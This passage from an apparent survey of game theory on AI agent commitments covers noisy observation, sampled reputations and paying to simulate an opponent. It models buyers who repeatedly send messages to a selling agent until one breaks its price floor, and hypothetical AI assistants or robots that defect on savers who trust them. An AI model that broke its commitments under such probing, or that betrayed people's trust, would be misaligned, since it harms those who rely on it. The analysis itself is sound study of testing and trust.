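These figures leave out the possibility that the owner adds a hold note after payment. Let *h* be the probability that this happens to a particular buyer, and suppose the agent delivers 99.9% of all other orders. The probability of delivery is then 0.999(1 − *h*). The buyer who pays 40 should go ahead if *h* is below about 60%, but the buyer who pays 99 should do so only if it is below about 0.9%. Neither buyer can learn anything about *h* by testing the agent further. They would have to look at the owner's record or find out whether someone independent controls the payment data.

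### Probing a price floor

A buyer who relies on a price floor gives up on a discount and pays 100. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets the selling agent to take 30 off its price. Each attempt is then worth 0.03 on average, so it makes financial sense to keep trying whenever an attempt costs less than that. If each attempt costs one cent, a buyer's software needs 1,000 attempts on average, which cost 10 and win 30. A reliability of 99.9% is far more than the buyer who prepays 40 needs, but here it gives buyers a reason to try to break the commitment.

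If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and wins a discount *G*, probing loses money on average when *p* is below *c*/*G*. For a one-cent attempt and a $30 discount, that threshold is 1 in 3,000. By the rule of three, testers need about 9,000 clean tests to support a rate that low, or about 3*G*/*c* tests in general. If a test costs as much as an attempt, testing costs about three times the discount, however little each attempt costs. In this example, that is $90.

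This calculation assumes that buyers choose their messages no better than the testers do and use a successful one only once. If a phrase works for 500 purchases, the total discount is $15,000 and the testing bill rises to about $45,000. The calculation doesn't work for a buyer with a better search method than the testers have.

The owner can also charge a fee for each offer. If the fee is five cents, a buyer who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts loses money on average. An honest buyer who makes ten offers pays 50 cents, which the owner could deduct from the final price. Limiting each buyer to 20 offers has a similar effect, since a determined buyer then has about a 2% chance of success and costs the owner about 60 cents on average. But buyers can get around the limit by opening new accounts, unless each account also costs something.

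How much evidence a commitment needs depends on who gains from a breach and how much another attempt costs. A rough estimate of the failure rate is often enough when the counterparty would lose from a breach and nobody can steer the agent into one. But if the counterparty would gain and can try again for a cent, even a very low failure rate may be too high.

### Commitments that others see imperfectly

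So far the agent's policy has been fixed, but an owner can choose a policy with the buyers' tests in mind. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that committing first can lose all its value if others observe the commitment with even slight noise. His example was two firms choosing how much to produce, but the same reasoning applies to the selling agent.

Suppose the owner chooses between a firm agent, which never sells below 100, and a flexible one, which sometimes does. The buyer either pays 100 or holds out for less. Each cell of the table lists the owner's payoff first, then the buyer's. The owner's payoff is 1 higher with the flexible agent whatever the buyer does, because that agent also sells to customers who would never pay 100.

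| | Buyer pays 100 | Buyer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm agent | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Flexible agent | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

If buyers can't tell which agent they face, the owner does better with the flexible agent whatever the buyers do. Buyers therefore hold out, and the owner gets 1. If buyers can always tell which agent they face, the owner chooses the firm agent, buyers pay, and the owner gets 2.

Suppose buyers have a test that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If they are certain that the owner chose the firm agent, they will treat a result of "flexible" as an error and pay 100 anyway. The owner can then switch to the flexible agent and get 3, so the firm agent can't be a stable choice. The only stable outcome in which nobody randomizes is a flexible agent and buyers who hold out, the same as with no test.

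Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomized choices. The example also has an equilibrium in which the owner chooses the firm agent 99% of the time. When a buyer's test then indicates a flexible agent, the agent is equally likely to be firm, with the test wrong (99% × 1%), or flexible, with the test right (1% × 99%). The buyer is therefore indifferent and holds out about 51% of the time, just enough to keep the owner from choosing the flexible agent more often. The owner gets 1.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that in nearly all games of this kind, with any number of players, at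 least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives small amounts of noise.

It is less clear that players would reach it. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations of players who gradually adjust their choices. Under all but one of the adjustment processes they analyzed, the population can settle on the outcome without commitment, and this is often the only outcome it can settle on.

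People did better in the laboratory. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for money. In each treatment, 20 students moved first and 20 moved second, and nobody met the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session 9 of 11 committed in each of the last three rounds.

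The commitment worked because second movers believed the signal. In the games with noise, only 16 of the 212 second movers who saw a signal of commitment acted against it. A buyer who believes test results may therefore give an owner more reason to commit than a buyer who finds reasons to discount them. But these were simple games with two choices each, and software that learns to bargain by trial and error may not behave as the students did.

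A test that is perfectly accurate but costs something raises a similar problem. A buyer who is certain what the owner chose has no reason to pay for a test, and if nobody tests, the owner has no reason to keep the commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the first move has a small cost, players get the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. Commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less than fully rational.

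In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) object that hardly anyone is completely certain what another person will do, so a test is nearly always worth something. They also study a first mover who doesn't know whether the other player can see the move. In their example, the first mover commits if the other player can see the move at least three quarters of the time, and players who can't see it respond as if they had. For the selling agent in the table, half is enough. A flexible agent would earn 1 from each buyer who sees that it is flexible and 3 from each who doesn't, so if half the buyers see, it averages 2, the same as a firm agent. The owner's commitment can therefore hold even if many buyers never run a test, provided the owner can't tell which ones do.

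*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models contests in which the second mover chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal. Such contests have an equilibrium with randomized choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

### Judging a seller by past orders

Buyers may know only how the agent handled some past orders. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) models this with a leader who commits to a probability for each of its actions. A follower sees *N* actions drawn independently from these probabilities, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and chooses the best response.

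Suppose the goods in the prepaid order cost the seller 25. If buyers knew the exact delivery rate, the most profitable rate for the seller would be 40%, the lowest rate at which they would still pay. The seller would make 40 − 0.4 × 25, or 30, per buyer. But if each buyer sees only a random sample of 100 past orders, the delivery rate in the sample is below 40% nearly half the time, and those buyers don't order. The seller's average profit falls to about 16 per buyer.

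Larger samples don't solve this, because nearly half of them still fall below 40%, if only by a little. Muthukumar and Sahai prove this more generally for leaders with two actions. If the ideal commitment involves randomizing, and the leader's payoff drops suddenly when the follower changes its response, the leader's loss doesn't disappear as *N* grows. In their simulations of security games, where a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker picks one to attack, the ideal commitment did badly on average.

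Their solution is to move the commitment slightly to the safe side, far enough that sampling errors rarely change the follower's response. For the prepaid order, the seller's best choices are roughly these:

| Past orders each buyer sees | Seller's best delivery rate | Seller's average profit per buyer | Average gain of a buyer who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 27.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 44% | 28.9 | 4 |
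| 10,000 | 41.5% | 29.6 | 1.5 |
| All | 40% | 30 | 0 |

The seller's shortfall from the ideal profit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Buyers do worse as their samples grow, because the seller needs a smaller margin for error and so delivers less often. A buyer who wants to do better than break even therefore needs to do more than measure the delivery rate accurately.

A leader might also hope to profit from sampling errors by misleading followers. Muthukumar and Sahai show that this can work. In one of their games, a leader whose follower sees a single draw gets 0.75 on average instead of the ideal 0.5. But the most that any leader can gain over the ideal payoff is

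*C* × *n* × √(*m*/*N*)

where *m* is roughly the number of the leader's options, *n* is the number of the follower's possible responses and *C* depends on the payoffs. With 100 times as many observations, the limit is a tenth as large.

Sampling error does not affect a commitment without randomness. A seller who ships every order has a perfect record in every sample, so a promise to always deliver is easier to convey than a promise to deliver at a certain rate. A seller who withholds one order in 1,000 also has a 90% chance of a perfect record over 100 orders, but this hardly matters to a buyer who needs only 40% of orders delivered.

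The model assumes that the past orders and the next one are drawn from the same distribution, which is false if the owner holds only the largest orders. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers commitments that others can observe only in part. This is closer to the position of a buyer who can run the agent's policy but can't see the owner's hold notes.

### Paying to test the other side

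*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* assumes that a player who pays for a test learns exactly what the other player will do. In its main example, a saver decides whether to hand $100,000 to a company's AI assistant. Each side gains $25,000 if the assistant cooperates, but if it defects, the saver loses the $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. Without a test, the saver should expect the assistant to defect and should not hand over the money.

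Suppose a test costs $7,000. An equilibrium with trust then has two conditions:

- The saver must be indifferent between testing and trusting blindly. A test saves her $100,000 whenever the assistant would defect, so the probability of defection has to be 7%.
- The company must be indifferent between cooperating, which earns $25,000, and defecting, which earns $150,000 if the saver doesn't test. She therefore has to trust blindly one time in six and test the other five.

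The saver gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. If the test cost $1,000, she would still test five times in six, because the company's payoffs would be the same, but the assistant would defect only 1% of the time. Cheaper tests make defection rarer without making tests more common. If the test cost more than $20,000, the saver would lose on average, so this equilibrium would disappear. Whenever testing costs something, there is also an equilibrium without trust, in which the saver walks away and the company mostly defects.

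For the prepaid order, the same calculation with a test that costs 1 gives a 2.5% chance of non-delivery, because the buyer stands to lose 40. The 97.5% delivery rate is far above the 40% the buyer needs. In some games, a lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would be better off if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that, if the test is cheap enough, such games have an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without the test.

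Testing can also hurt the player who does it. In one of the paper's games, the tester gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when no test is possible. If testing is free, there is another equilibrium in which the other player chooses a tougher action, knowing that the tester will see it and give way, so the tester gets 1 and the other player gets 2. A price floor can work the same way. A buyer who can't inspect the selling agent may hold out for 90, but one who can see that it never goes below 100 has to pay 100 or leave. The agent's owner therefore has good reason to make the floor easy to test. In *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, testing can never help the player who is tested.

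Testing can leave both players worse off if the tested one has secrets. In another example, two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them will protect his profits with a four-letter password. If his partner can run an exact copy of him, she can learn the password and take the money. He expects this, so he refuses to start the business. Disclosing a selling agent's whole policy might similarly reveal a supplier's prices or an account code, so its owner may refuse to disclose it.

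### When a test reveals only a rate

When an agent acts partly by chance, a test may reveal how often it delivers but not whether it will deliver the next order. This unpredictability can protect a secret, such as a randomly chosen password, but *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows that it can also remove the benefit of testing.

Alice gains 20 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects, so she breaks even when it cooperates 100/120, or 83.3%, of the time. Suppose Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates. He can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the test result. He can keep lowering the rate until it reaches 83.3%. At that point trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average, so she can't recover the cost of the test and has no reason to run it. Without a test,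 Bob does best with a robot that always defects, and Alice walks away.

The paper extends this to every game in which the simulated player sees the other's move before acting and must not choose a response if another would be better for both players. An agent that sees the payment record before deciding whether to ship is in this position. If buyers accept any delivery rate above 40%, an owner who controls the rate has reason to set it barely above 40%.

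The argument assumes that Alice takes any deal that is better than none once she has paid for the test. If she could bind herself to reject any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would have to offer one that cooperates at least that often. But she would then need to convince Bob of her commitment.

Alice can do better without such a commitment if she has a safer way to deal. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, by using a more secure bank in a place with higher taxes. Each side then gains 10 if the robot cooperates, while a defection costs her 25 and earns Bob 25. She prefers full trust when

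20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) ≥ 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the robot's cooperation rate. This holds when *q* is at least 75/85, or 88.2%. If Bob goes below that rate, Alice switches to partial trust and his average payoff falls from about 29 to 12, so he has reason to stop there. Alice then earns about 5.9 on average, enough to cover a test that costs 2. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly sends the 88.2% robot and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes tests and sometimes trusts partially without testing, and both make a profit.

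This works only if the robot can't tell whether it is being trusted partially or fully. A buyer could try something similar by paying through a service that charges more but refunds most of the money if the goods don't arrive, as long as neither the agent nor its owner can see how the buyer paid.
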